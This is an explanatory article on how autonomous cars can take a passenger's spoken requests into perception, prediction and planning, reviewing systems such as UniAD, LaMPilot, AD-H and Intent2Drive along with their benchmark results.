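# Human-centric autonomous driving: putting a passenger's spoken intent into perception, prediction and planning

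## Driving systems, passengers and spoken intent

An autonomous vehicle, or self-driving car, uses sensors such as cameras and software to steer, accelerate and brake with little or no help from a person. Its passenger usually supplies a destination and perhaps a driving mode. Research on human-centric autonomous driving aims to let passengers also say in ordinary language how the trip should go, and to have the car adjust its driving in response. The work draws on robotics and computer vision and, since 2023, on large language models, the networks behind chatbots.

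A passenger might say, "Stay behind the bus until the junction, then move left." Any taxi driver could do this, but software has to solve several problems to do it. It must identify which vehicle is "the bus". Until the junction, it must pass up gaps in the next lane that it would otherwise use. Then it must drop that restriction and move left. Where such a request could enter the driving system depends on how the system is designed.

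### Perception, prediction and planning

Driving software conventionally runs as a sequence of stages. Perception uses sensor data to detect and locate objects, track them from one moment to the next, and find the lanes. Prediction estimates how other road users will move. Planning then chooses a trajectory for the ego vehicle (the car the system is driving), which specifies its position at each moment of the next few seconds. A controller converts that trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

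The bus request involves perception, prediction and planning. Perception has to connect the words "the bus" to a particular vehicle, which researchers call grounding. Prediction matters because the bus may pull in at a stop, and staying behind it would then mean waiting at the kerb. Only the last part of the request, "move left", is clearly a planning task.

In a modular system, a separate model or program does each job and passes its result to the next. Teams can build and test the parts independently, which is why most of the industry used this design when Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) proposed an alternative in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*. They argued that information is lost at each hand-over and that errors accumulate because each part has its own objective. If the perception module passes on only a box with a position and a speed, the planner cannot recover the fact that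 the object was a bus.

An end-to-end model is a single trained network that turns sensor data into a trajectory or control signals. The term now covers a range of designs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces them from early networks that mapped a camera image directly to a steering angle to current systems that keep maps, object lists and forecasts inside them. A planning-oriented system is an end-to-end model of the later type. It has recognisable perception and prediction parts, but its designers train them together to serve the final plan. This distinguishes it both from modular systems and from networks with nothing inspectable between pixels and steering.

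### What reaches UniAD's planner

Hu and colleagues' UniAD is the standard example of planning-oriented design. It converts images from cameras all round the car into a bird's-eye view, a grid of features seen from above. Four modules then work on that grid and communicate through queries, which are vectors that each gather information about one thing, such as a nearby car or a lane divider.

The first module detects and tracks road users, and the second marks out lanes, dividers, crossings and drivable area. Their queries go to a motion module, which forecasts six possible paths for each road user over six seconds. A fourth module predicts which cells of the grid will be occupied over the next two seconds. One query represents the ego vehicle. It passes through tracking and motion forecasting with the others, so when it reaches the planner, it already reflects how the car might interact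 with surrounding traffic.

Hu and colleagues tested whether this chain improves planning. On nuScenes, a public collection of recorded city drives, a planner without the intermediate tasks deviated from the human driver's path by 1.13 metres on average and had a collision rate of 0.77 per cent. With all of the tasks, the figures fell to 1.00 metres and 0.43 per cent.

The passenger's contribution comes in at the end, and it is tiny. UniAD has no predefined route, so its planner needs to know which way to go, and the designers gave it a navigation command: turn left, turn right or keep forward. Each option has its own learned vector. The planner combines the chosen vector with the ego-vehicle query, consults the bird's-eye view again and produces a trajectory. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving Supplementary Material*, give its length as six points covering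 three seconds. A last step adjusts the predicted trajectory $\hat\tau$ to avoid collisions, by searching for the trajectory $\tau$ that minimises

$$f(\tau,\hat\tau,\hat O)=\lambda_{\text{coord}}\lVert\tau-\hat\tau\rVert_2+\lambda_{\text{obs}}\sum_t D(\tau_t,\hat O^t)$$

The first term keeps the result close to the original plan. The second grows as the car nears a cell that the forecast $\hat O$ marks as occupied. Neither term depends on what the passenger wants.

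A choice among three options carries less than two bits of information. None of the three means "stay behind the bus". The closest is "keep forward", which fits overtaking equally well. There is also no way to represent "until the junction". At 30 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 25 metres in three seconds, and the junction may well be farther away than that.

Guan and colleagues explain that the command was added to resolve an ambiguity. In the data used to train the first networks that copied human drivers, the same image of a crossroads could go with a left turn, a right turn or neither. Conditional imitation learning, a method from 2018, solved this by giving the network a high-level command along with the image. The command tells the network which recorded behaviour to copy, but it is poorly suited to expressing what a passenger wants. Hua, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling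 the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that dataset builders usually infer the command afterwards from the path the human drove. In one of their examples, a car going straight on through a roundabout swings far enough sideways to be labelled "turn left". In another, a driver changes lanes early for a distant turn while the label still reads "go forward". The "move left" in the bus request could run into the same problem.

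### Two ways of testing

UniAD's figures come from an open-loop test, which scores predictions on recorded drives without letting them change what happens next. The usual yardstick is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance in metres between the predicted positions $\hat p_t$ and the recorded ones $p_t$:

$$\mathrm{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert\hat p_t-p_t\rVert$$

ADE is easy to compute and reproduce, but it can penalize a model for following a passenger's request. If the recorded driver overtook the bus, a model that obeys "stay behind the bus" scores worse than one that ignores the passenger, because ADE measures distance from the recorded path. Models can also use the car's own speed as a shortcut. In *Is Ego Status All You Need*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that on nuScenes, where the driving is mostly simple, models that receive this speed rely heavily on it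 and underuse the camera images.

In a closed-loop test, the model's actions move the car, usually in a simulator, and so change what the model sees next, which means a small error can grow. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024), a survey, noted that UniAD had no closed-loop results at that point. Its later results were poor. In Hua and colleagues' comparison on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 simulated routes, the larger version of UniAD has an open-loop error of 0.73 metres and succeeds on 16 per cent of routes. One version of TCP, an earlier planner, has a larger open-loop error of 1.96 metres but succeeds on 20 per cent.

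A driving system can receive the right instruction, such as "turn left", and still fail to carry it out. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, took 269 turns from three simulators that reconstruct real streets and scored each turn separately. UniAD passed 57 per cent of the turns in one simulator, 9 per cent in the second and 4 per cent in the third, while replays of the human drivers passed 88 to 100 per cent. UniAD skipped the turn in at most 3 per cent of cases, but left the road in 36 to 52 per cent. Late commands and inaccurate routes could not account for the failures they studied across models; small heading errors inside the junction were a better explanation.

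It is less clear whether the command has much influence. Hu and colleagues show UniAD's planned path changing a good deal between two consecutive frames with different commands. Hua and colleagues ran a broader check on another end-to-end model, Transfuser, using NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short plans made from recorded frames. Transfuser scored 84.0 with the correct commands, 84.4 with no command and 84.7 with random ones. Yet they also show Transfuser planning a path against the traffic in a roundabout when given the command "turn right". The command can change an individual plan, sometimes dangerously, but whether it was right barely affects a score built from collisions, road-keeping, comfort and progress, so a high driving score is no evidence that a car does as its passenger asks.

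### What a passenger can want

In this field, intent is the outcome or way of travelling that a passenger wants, as distinct from the words used to express it. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for driving models that take instructions, defines following an instruction as selecting and executing the requested behaviour from among safe, legal and physically feasible alternatives when the navigation route does not already determine which one the car takes. Under this definition, a car that turns left because its route goes left is not following an instruction.

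The simplest request a passenger can make is for a single manoeuvre, such as a turn or a lane change, which is over once the car has done it. A request for a place is harder because the words have to pick out one physical target. In work by You and colleagues, "park in space B204" counts as done only when the car has stood inside B204 at a valid angle for long enough, so parking neatly in the next space is a failure.

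Other requests have no single point at which they are complete. A manner of driving, such as "gently" or "a bit faster", affects everything the car does and rarely includes a number. A lasting condition requires or forbids some behaviour over a stretch of road or until some event. You et al. check such conditions from the start of the stretch to its end, and a car that stops before reaching the stretch gets no credit for compliance. The bus request is a lasting condition followed by a manoeuvre, and the order matters. In the benchmark's scheme it would count as a long-horizon program, the most demanding of four categories, because the system has to keep track of which stage it has reached.

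Passengers sometimes express a need without making a request. Somebody who says "I feel sick" probably wants softer braking and may want to stop. The benchmark doesn't cover this kind of intent, because all four of its categories begin with an explicit instruction. A fixed menu of commands is also least useful here, since the passenger hasn't chosen a command.

### From advice to language models

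Experiments with sentences in place of menus predate UniAD. Talk2Car, a dataset of written commands about objects in street scenes, appeared in 2019. The same year, in *Grounding Human-to-Vehicle Advice for Self-driving Vehicles*, Kim, Misu and colleagues (2019) trained a network to drive with advice. They separated advice about what to do ("drive slow in a school zone") from advice about where to look ("there is a pedestrian crossing"). They preferred "advice" to "command" because a passenger may not be watching the road closely enough to give orders.

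Their network turns the sentence into a vector and multiplies it element by element with the features of each region of the camera image. Attention weights then determine how much each region contributes to the predicted speed and steering angle. The researchers also trained the network with a "no advice" placeholder so that the car could drive when nobody had spoken. They expected advice to come mostly at the start of a ride. One of their examples, "drive gently (occupant gets carsick)", includes both a manner of driving and the need behind it.

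Advice improved the network's predictions, but this result doesn't show what would have happened if the passenger had asked for something other than what the driver did. Annotators watched 5,675 clips of about 20 seconds and described, as a driving instructor might, what the driver was doing and what deserved attention. The researchers then reworded the descriptions of actions as instructions, so every instruction matched what the driver had done and gave the network a hint about the recording.

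Large language models improved the prospects for using spoken intent in 2023, because they could interpret phrasings absent from driving datasets. That autumn, Can Cui and colleagues used them to bring verbal commands into driving decisions and to personalise the ride through continued verbal feedback. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) cited that work in *Human-Centric Autonomous Systems With LLMs for User Command Reasoning* and proposed the larger goal of joining human intent to planning-oriented driving of the UniAD kind, with its perception, prediction and planning. Their own experiment, however, used only text, and asked language models which of a car's systems a given command would require.

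### Language that steers and language that describes

Much of the research since then has centred on the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes images and text and outputs driving actions or a trajectory. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which a vision encoder turns the images into vectors, a language model processes them together with the text, and an action decoder produces either control signals or points along a path.

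Language has several uses in these systems, and most of them give the passenger no say. In the earliest designs that Jiang and colleagues describe, a language model described the scene or suggested manoeuvres while a conventional controller drove. Guan and colleagues distinguish language as a training signal, as an interface for instructions or explanations, and as part of the machinery that generates the action. A model might learn from thousands of questions and answers about traffic and then drive with no text input. Another might explain afterwards why it braked. Both can be valuable, the second especially to a nervous passenger, but neither lets anyone in the car ask for something different. When a system does accept text, some inputs are requests, such as "overtake the truck when safe", while others are questions, such as "is it safe to change lanes now?", which call for an answer and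 not a change in trajectory.

Papers differ in what they mean by "instruction". *UniUGP* (2025) presents a model that reasons in text about the scene and plans a trajectory to match an instruction. For that task, its designers use the shape of the recorded path to derive the instructions, which are navigation commands such as going straight, turning left or turning right. The passenger can therefore express about as little as with UniAD.

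## From spoken request to a command the planner can run

Engineers can make a car accept more than "left", "right" and "forward" without building a new driving system, by putting a language model in front of an existing planner. Speech recognition first turns the passenger's words into text. The language model interprets the text and writes the result in an intermediate form that the planner can already use, which may be a category, a short program or a phrase from a restricted vocabulary. A planner or controller then executes it.

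Interpreting a request usually takes more than the passenger's words. In *LLM4AD* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2024), the language model also receives a standing message from the developers setting out the task and the traffic rules, a description of nearby traffic in sentences such as "A vehicle is located 50 meters ahead", and a record of the same passenger's earlier rides. The model works from the perception system's output and plays no part in perception itself.

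The split lets engineers read the intermediate form when something goes wrong. It also lets the planner keep its own collision checks and continue driving while the language model, which may take seconds, is still working. But little of the passenger's request reaches the planner except what the intermediate form can express. A passenger who says "I'm going to be late" is stating a fact about a deadline, and most of the forms that researchers have tried cannot represent deadlines.

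### Which of the car's systems does a command need?

In 2023 Yang and colleagues tested interpretation without a planner. They collected 1,099 written commands of the kind people give inside a car and asked a language model eight yes/no questions about each. Seven questions covered whether the command needs outside perception, in-cabin monitoring, localisation, vehicle control, the entertainment system, personal data or a network connection, and the eighth covered whether it could break traffic law. For "Make an illegal U-turn here", GPT-4 answered yes to perception, localisation, vehicle control and law-breaking, and no to the other four.

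GPT-4 was the best of the four models they tried. It was right on 89.02 per cent of single questions, but on all eight for only 38.03 per cent of commands. Multiplication accounts for the gap. If errors fall independently, the chance of eight correct answers is the product of the eight accuracies $a_k$, which ranged from 74.89 to 94.45 per cent:

$$\prod_{k=1}^{8}a_k\approx 0.39$$

That is very close to the observed result, so the mistakes must have been scattered over many commands. If they had all fallen on the same few hard commands, GPT-4 could have got about three quarters of the commands fully right. Keyword rules did far worse, answering 69.19 per cent of questions correctly and getting 4.09 per cent of commands fully right.

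GPT-4 did worst on the question about in-cabin monitoring, where even GPT-3.5 scored higher. Of GPT-4's 276 errors on it, 259 were a "yes" where the answer key had "no". This was mostly due to the prompt, which defined in-cabin monitoring as sensors that watch the occupants, then extended the definition to everything else in the cabin, including the seats, windows, multimedia system and alerts. GPT-4's answers followed that definition, as 155 of the errors concerned things like calls, radio and video, and 71 concerned alerts to the occupants. A worked example in the same prompt, "Call my friend Carol", even has "yes" as its model answer to this question. Yang and colleagues concede that it is hard to call GPT-4's answers wrong. But the vague definition explains only part of the shortfall. If GPT-4 had answered this question perfectly, the same multiplication would give about 52 per cent.

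To find out which parts of the prompt helped, they ran GPT-3.5 on a sample of 100 commands. With neither explanations nor worked examples, it got 13 commands fully right. Explaining the eight questions raised that to 22 or 26, depending on the layout. Worked examples alone raised it to 35, and the two together to 40 or 42. A single example didn't help, a second raised the total from 23 to 40, and further examples changed almost nothing. On 100 commands, a difference of two or three could easily be chance, but the jump at the second example probably isn't. Examples probably help because they show how the people who wrote the answer key decided borderline cases, which the definition didn't.

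Far stronger models have since replaced both of these, so the percentages are out of date. But accuracy still multiplies across judgements, so a system that is 99 per cent accurate on each of eight judgements gets something wrong in about one command in 13.

### A driving style and a confirmation question

The narrowest intermediate form is a category. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) sorts requests into fast, comfort and stop. The first two are the kind of whole-ride advice that Kim and colleagues left for later work. Whisper, a speech recogniser, transcribes the request, and the language model GPT-4.1-mini rewrites it as a question in a fixed format, such as "You want me to drive faster, is this correct?" Once the passenger agrees, the software converts the category to 0, 1 or 2.

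That digit joins seven other numbers, among them the car's speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the colour of the next traffic light. Together they are the input to a driving agent that has learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. There is one agent for fast and one for comfort, and both obey a stop. Once a second, the active agent chooses a change in speed of up to 3 metres per second, and it controls nothing else. The two rewards share the same terms for collisions, speeding, red lights and pedestrians. The rest differs:

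$$R_{\text{fast}}=2f_{\text{TTC}}+3f_{\text{gap}}+3\,\frac{v}{v_{\text{lim}}}$$

$$R_{\text{comfort}}=2f_{\text{TTC}}+1.5f_{\text{gap}}+1.5\,\frac{v}{v_{\text{lim}}}-\text{jerk}^2$$

The term $f_{\text{TTC}}$ drops steeply when a collision is less than two seconds away. The term $f_{\text{gap}}$ is highest at the time gaps human drivers keep when following another car, roughly one to two seconds. The reward counts speed $v$ only up to the limit $v_{\text{lim}}$, so "fast" never means speeding. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as roughness.

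If a passenger says "I'm going to be late", the language model would presumably propose driving faster, the passenger would say yes, and the agent would receive a 0. In 25 simulated runs for each style, none with a collision, the fast agent averaged 4.51 metres per second and the comfort agent 4.40. That saves about 15 seconds on a ten-minute ride, but shrinks the average gap to the vehicle ahead from 6.4 seconds to 3.0. The simulated road has a single lane each way and two sets of traffic lights, so driving faster could never save much time. The category also leaves out other things that might have helped, such as another route, an overtake or a reliable arrival time.

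The language model proposed the right style for 32 of 33 test requests. The exception was a request to stop, for which it proposed the comfort style. The system asks the passenger to confirm each proposal before acting on it, so that the passenger can catch such mistakes. But it also asks before stopping, and a passenger who needs the car to stop at once may not have time to answer.

Two more language-model steps handle cases where the car seems to disobey. One checks whether the car's action conflicts with the confirmed request for a safety reason, and if it does, the other explains why in a sentence or two. Braoui and colleagues assessed these explanations only by reading them. One odd explanation, for a burst of acceleration during a comfort ride, was that the car was about to "smoothly merge with traffic ahead", although it cannot change lanes on that road. The explaining model has access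 to the request, the action and a summary of the surroundings, but not to the agent's calculations, so the reason it gives can be plausible without being the real one.

### A short program

Programs can express numbers, conditions and the order of events. In *LaMPilot*, by Ma, Cui and colleagues (2024), a language model writes a program for each request. According to Cui and colleagues, the model receives the instruction, a text description of the situation and the documentation for a set of driving functions. It returns Python code that calls those functions, and an executor runs the code in the simulator.

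For "I'm going to be late", such a program might look up the speed limit, raise the target speed to match it, check for a gap in the next lane and move over if the vehicle ahead is slower. That is much more than a 0, but the passenger made none of these decisions, and a nervous passenger who is late may not want any overtaking. The program could also handle the request to stay behind the bus until the junction and then move left. It could use a loop to keep the car behind the bus until the junction and then start the lane change, provided that some function reports which vehicle is a bus.

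The LaMPilot benchmark contains 4,900 traffic scenes in a simple simulator of highways and junctions, with 500 reserved for testing. Each scene has a short instruction, such as "Move to the middle lane and drive at 30 mph", and a goal that software can check. The driving score in the last column combines safety margins, steadiness of speed and time taken.

| Driver | Tasks completed | Collisions | Driving score |
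|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based driver that ignores the instruction | 20.4% | 0.0% | 17.3 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 72.4% | 4.1% | 28.5 |
| GPT-4, three examples | 84.7% | 1.0% | 55.9 |
| GPT-4, human feedback | 92.7% | 0.9% | 64.0 |
| Human with a keyboard | 98.0% | 0.0% | 84.6 |

The rule-based driver never received the instruction but still completed a fifth of the tasks, because passengers sometimes ask for what a sensible driver would do anyway. Llama 2, a weaker language model, completed exactly the same share without examples, which suggests that its programs hardly affected the car. With three examples, it completed 63.3 per cent. In the feedback condition, a person commented on each run, the model revised its code, and the system stored the programs that the person liked. Even with this feedback, GPT-4 scored only 67.6 for keeping clear of possible collisions, while the human driver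 scored 93.4.

Cui and colleagues argue that language models are valuable because they can make sense of vague remarks such as "I do not want my friends to wait for me." Their benchmark can't test this, because its reviewers sent back any instruction that was ambiguous or did not point to a single goal. The 92.7 per cent is therefore a success rate for clear requests. Talk2Drive, a related system, has since run this kind of code on a real car.

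They also tried the approach in CARLA, a more realistic simulator, where the car got its directions in words instead of coordinates. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. The language model scored 0 without examples, 17.3 with three, and 65.4 with 50 pieces of code learned from human feedback. Two expert driving programs scored 63.4 and 68.1. However, the simulator gave the language model an exact description of the car's surroundings. On a real road, that description would come from perception and include its errors.

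### A new command at every step

A program written at the start of a manoeuvre can go stale as traffic changes. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *AD-H*, have a language model issue a fresh command at each decision step. Their planner is a vision-language model with 3 or 7 billion parameters. It takes four camera views and an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection", and writes a mid-level command such as "Slow down to ensure safety." A much smaller controller, with 350 million parameters, converts this into five points for the car to drive through. If $x_t$ is the sensor input at step $t$ and $i$ the instruction, then the planner $f$ and the controller $g$ produce the points $y_t$ as

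$$y_t=g\big(f(x_t,i),\,x_t,\,i\big)$$

The system uses 26 phrases, which combine into more than 170 commands. Thirteen of the phrases describe what is on the road, seven concern speed, five steering and one braking. To get training data, Zhang and colleagues wrote rules that derive commands from recorded driving. If the recorded car was well below its target speed, for instance, the rules produce "Significantly below target speed, accelerate if safe." The rules labelled 1.15 million frames without hand annotation. Three licensed drivers checked 100 of the commands and judged 92 per cent correct on average.

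The main comparison is with LMDrive, a single model that goes straight from instruction and sensor data to the car's path. On LangAuto, a closed-loop test in CARLA with routes given in words, AD-H had a driving score of 44.0 against LMDrive's 36.2. On the shortest routes, AD-H scored 77.5 against 66.5, and the car got stuck in 12.5 per cent of runs, compared with 56.3 per cent for LMDrive. Another experiment tests the effect of the mid-level commands. A controller that received only the instruction scored 60.7, and one that also received mid-level commands scored 74.6. The gain came from route completion, which rose from 65.7 to 90.5 per cent. The infraction score worsened from 0.91 to 0.80, where 1 means no infractions.

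So an intermediate layer of language helps the car drive, but its benefit to the passenger is less clear, because none of the 26 phrases expresses a wish. No phrase covers staying behind a vehicle, changing lanes or hurrying. The speed phrases refer to a target speed, which a late passenger has no way to raise. The controller also receives the original sentence, which still contains the wish, but the sentences it trained on were navigation instructions.

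Requests with an "until" are also difficult because neither AD-H nor LMDrive keeps a record of earlier frames or instructions. When Zhang and colleagues tested longer instructions, they therefore had to add visible landmarks so that a single image would show where to turn. One instruction was to go straight until the car sees a turning with palm trees. AD-H also outscored LMDrive on these longer instructions, by 62.1 to 49.1.

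### Advice to a trained planner

Another option is to train the planner itself to take sentences as an extra input. *DME-Driver* (Han, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does this with UniAD, which normally accepts only three navigation commands. A vision-language model called the Decision-Maker takes in the current camera frame and the three before it. It outputs a description of the scene, a list of what a driver should be watching and a driving decision, such as "I will stay and wait." The adapted UniAD, called the Executor, uses this text to plan the car's motion.

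A text encoder first converts the sentences into vectors $T$. An attention step then mixes them into the bird's-eye-view features $B$:

$$B'=\mathrm{Attention}(Q=B,\;K=T,\;V=T)+B$$

The features act as queries that draw on the relevant parts of the text, and adding $B$ back preserves the original information. The scene description and the advice on what to watch go to the tracking and occupancy modules, and the decision goes to the planner, so language reaches perception and prediction as well as planning. Training penalizes planned motion that contradicts the decision, such as accelerating after a decision to stop.

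The effect on accuracy was modest. In an open-loop test, the average planning error fell from UniAD's 1.03 metres to 0.97, and the collision rate fell from 0.31 to 0.27 per cent. Replacing the Decision-Maker's text with reference text from the dataset gave 0.94 metres and 0.28 per cent. Some improvement is expected when the text describes what the human driver went on to do, because it contains part of the answer.

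*Driving with Advice* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) restricts the advice to a fixed set of basic directions and speeds, again chosen by a vision-language model. The planner is a diffusion model, which refines random noise step by step into a trajectory. The last stage of training rewards it for safety, comfort and agreement with the intended behaviour. The system scored 91.5 on the NAVSIM benchmark, which is a strong driving result. The score is weak evidence that the planner follows the advice, however, because Hua and colleagues found that another model's NAVSIM score barely changed when they fed it random commands.

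In both systems the advice comes from a model's view of the road, not from anyone in the car. They matter here because a passenger's sentence could enter a modern planner the same way, although Han and colleagues' experiments do not test this. A planner that treats language as advice can also discount it. *HCRMP*, in which a language model gives hints to a reinforcement-learning planner, builds on this, motivated by an evaluation in which a leading language model avoided hallucination only about 58 per cent of the time on driving-related tasks. But a planner that can disregard a bad hint can just as easily disregard a passenger's reasonable request.

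### Needs that the passenger has not put into words

In *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue that words alone are not enough to understand a passenger. A human driver would also notice that somebody is pale, holding a baby or staring at the clock. Their system, Intent2Drive, uses speech, personal details, emotional and physical state, behaviour, any emergency and the circumstances of the trip to infer what the passenger needs.

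It works in two stages. A language model first estimates the passenger's state, $m=(g,u,c,p,\rho)$, where $g$ is the goal of the trip, $u$ its urgency, $c$ the passenger's condition, $p$ their travel preference and $\rho$ their tolerance of risk. It then uses this state to derive an objective for the planner, $z=(o,d)$, where $o$ is a destination and $d$ is one of three driving styles: aggressive, standard or conservative. This objective is nearly as narrow as Braoui and colleagues' three categories, but the two methods differ in how much evidence they use to choose one.

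The training data come from 1,120 usable records, collected through questionnaires and interviews in which 226 adults described realistic trips. For each record, GPT-4o wrote a minimally changed variant that called for a different driving style. Luo and colleagues kept 240 of the real records for testing and trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on most of the others together with the variants.

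One record shows why context can matter. A mother with a one-month-old baby asks the car to drive as smoothly as possible, but doesn't mention that she is making an urgent trip to hospital after a family accident. A system that detected only the urgency would speed up. The correct objective, which the participants reviewed, is to drive there conservatively. "I'm going to be late" could also call for any of the three styles, depending on who says it and what state they are in.

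On the test records, the trained model chose the right destination in 81.25 per cent of cases and the right driving style in 85.42 per cent. Without training, the same model scored 37.50 and 60.83 per cent. Estimating the passenger's state first improved accuracy by 2 points for the destination and 4 for the style, compared with a model that went directly to the objective. The most interesting result came when Luo and colleagues started with the passenger's words and added the other information piece by piece. The accuracy figures in that experiment average destination and style.

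| Information available | Accuracy of the objective |
|---|---|
| Words only | 51.25% |
| + personal details | 53.96% |
| + emotional and physical state | 57.50% |
| + behaviour | 58.54% |
| + emergency | 58.96% |
| + circumstances of the trip | 83.34% |

About three quarters of the gain comes from the last row, but there is reason to discount it because the dataset gives the circumstances as a written summary, which can contain the answer. The mother's record includes the words "urgently needs to reach the hospital due to a family accident", and the correct destination is "Hospital". A real car would have to infer this from cameras, microphones and a booking. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their system takes text records and not raw observations from the cabin. They also note that GPT-4o extracted the reference labels for the passenger's state, so those scores measure agreement with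 GPT-4o's labels rather than with what the passenger felt.

To test whether the objective could steer a car, they connected it to a route planner and a diffusion-based trajectory planner in the nuPlan simulator. Because nuPlan has no passengers, they paired its traffic scenes with passenger records by hand. Different objectives produced different trajectories in the same scene. On one set of scenes, the system's overall driving score was 93.02 when the other cars replayed their recorded movements and 84.05 when those cars could react. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, scored 92.84 and 92.12, respectively. These scores measure general driving quality, not passenger satisfaction, and no passengers have yet ridden with the system.

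The model picked the wrong driving style in about one test case in seven, and a sick passenger who gets an aggressive ride is worse off than in a car that doesn't guess. Even a correct label may not fit, since two people who both want "aggressive" driving can disagree about following distance or overtaking. The inference can also conflict with what the passenger said. In another record, an exhausted housekeeper asks the car to drive "smoothly and safely", and the reference answer is the standard style, not the conservative one. She approved that label, but a car that learns to discount plain requests will sometimes discount one it should follow.

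A confirmation question like the one Braoui and colleagues use would catch some of these errors, but Intent2Drive has no such step. Passengers can repeat a request if they notice that the car has misinterpreted it, but they have no similar way to correct the car if it has classified them as anxious and slowed down without telling them.

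## Language in perception and prediction

To carry out the instruction "park behind the white van", a car has to find the van and predict whether the van is about to drive off. Most of the intermediate forms described above cannot refer to a particular vehicle, so researchers have also tried using the passenger's words directly in perception and prediction.

### Matching a phrase to an object

The basic grounding procedure has four steps. A text encoder turns the words into a vector $t$. A detector proposes candidate objects in the camera image, and an image encoder turns each candidate $i$ into a vector $o_i$ of the same length. The system then scores each candidate against the words, most simply with an inner product, and selects the one with the highest score:

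$$s_i=t\cdot o_i,\qquad i^*=\arg\max_i s_i$$

During training, the system adjusts both encoders so that the right object scores higher than the others.

*Talk2Car* (Deruyttere, Vandenhende and colleagues, 2019) tested this procedure and several alternatives on commands to self-driving cars. Paid workers watched 20-second clips from nuScenes, picked a frame and an object, and wrote a command involving that object, such as "Turn around and park in front of that vehicle in the shade." This produced 11,959 commands for 850 clips. A model receives one image and one command and must draw a box around the object. Its answer is correct if its box and the true box overlap by more than half of the area the two cover together.

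The inner-product model chose among 64 candidate regions and was right 35.31 per cent of the time. The best of the seven methods reached 50.51 per cent. It processed the command and the image in ten steps, attending to different parts each time, and used no list of candidates. A crude baseline, which guessed among candidates matching a noun in the command, was right 9.70 per cent of the time. But when given perfectly drawn boxes to choose from, the same baseline reached 54 per cent and beat every trained model. Much of the difficulty in 2019 was evidently in detecting the objects.

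Deruyttere and colleagues also blanked out the commands. The inner-product model fell to 21.65 per cent. But a variant that also used the whole image and the position of each box scored no higher with the command (38.70 per cent) than without it (40.37 per cent), apparently because it had learned which objects people tend to mention.

Scores have since risen a good deal. *Think Before You Drive* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier specialised model scored 74.62 per cent on Talk2Car, while three general-purpose vision-language models, all small by current standards, scored between 42 and 61 per cent. The paper's own system, ThinkDeeper, estimates how the scene will develop before it chooses an object, and it took first place on the Talk2Car leaderboard. On a separate set of ambiguous commands, the earlier specialised model scored 69.45 per cent. All of these tests mark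 a single answer as right or wrong, so they give no credit for recognising that a command needs clarification.

Talk2Car has no dialogues for unclear commands, and its first version had no paths for the car to follow. In a 2022 paper on predicting trajectories from the commands, Deruyttere and three colleagues addressed the lack of paths.

### Three dimensions and more than one frame

To park behind the van, a car needs the van's distance and its position a second later, and a box drawn on an image gives neither. *Language Prompt for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2023) extended the task to 3D positions and to video from six cameras. Its NuPrompt dataset has 40,147 descriptions, such as "the cars in the process of overtaking", which fit an average of 7.4 objects each. Annotators labelled objects by colour, action and position, and GPT-3.5 turned combinations of these labels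 into sentences. A system has to find every object that fits a description and follow it from frame to frame.

PromptTrack, a system by Wu and colleagues, combines the words of a description with image features, tracks everything it detects and estimates the probability that each track fits the description. It scored 0.259 on a measure that penalises missed objects, false alarms and swapped identities, where 1 is perfect. Its recall, the share of described objects that it found, was 36.6 per cent. When they removed the language step and counted every tracked object as an answer, recall rose only to 43.5 per cent, so the tracker itself was apparently missing more than half of the described objects. PromptTrack also forecasts the movement of the objects it picks out, with an average displacement error of 2.17 metres over eight frames.

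Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) built *NuGrounding*, a much larger successor to NuPrompt, by generating 2.2 million prompts from templates that combine up to four attributes: category, appearance, movement and direction from the ego vehicle. They varied the number of attributes to keep models from relying on category alone. If a scene contains only one car, "the moving red car in my front left" and "the car" mean the same object, and a model that trains mostly on such scenes learns to ignore everything except "car". Their system gives a language model the sentence and the detector's list of 3D objects, then uses the output to filter the list. It reached a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.64, so about four in ten of the objects it picked were wrong. The templates also can't distinguish between some objects, such as two white vans parked one beyond the other, which would match on all four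 attributes.

The best recent 3D results depend on sensors besides cameras. *Talk2Sensors* (Guan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) combined a camera with radar and with lidar, which measures distance using laser pulses. Trained annotators wrote 8,682 descriptions covering 20,558 objects. The system, TSFormer, weights the sensors according to the words, so it can rely on the camera for a phrase about colour and on the radar for a phrase about speed. The scores below are mean average precision, a measure out of 100 that is higher when a system finds the described objects with accurate boxes and few false alarms.

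| Input to TSFormer | Whole area | Corridor ahead of the car |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, lidar and radar | 51.0 | 66.5 |
| Lidar and radar | 48.3 | 63.4 |
| Lidar only | 46.2 | 59.8 |
| Camera only | 10.1 | 16.3 |
| Radar only | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| All three sensors, no text | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The last row shows that the words affect the result here, unlike in the blanked-command test on Talk2Car. The camera-only result is discouraging for cars without lidar, since a camera can show that a van is white but can locate it only roughly.

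These descriptions are also easier to resolve than ordinary speech. They average 20 words and often include distances in metres, and reviewers sent back any that were ambiguous. On an older benchmark, TSFormer located 62.8 per cent of objects that were the only one of their kind in the scene, but 47.6 per cent where there were several. Those two figures may be unreliable, because in the same comparison a rival system has a higher score under a strict overlap threshold than under a lenient one, which is impossible.

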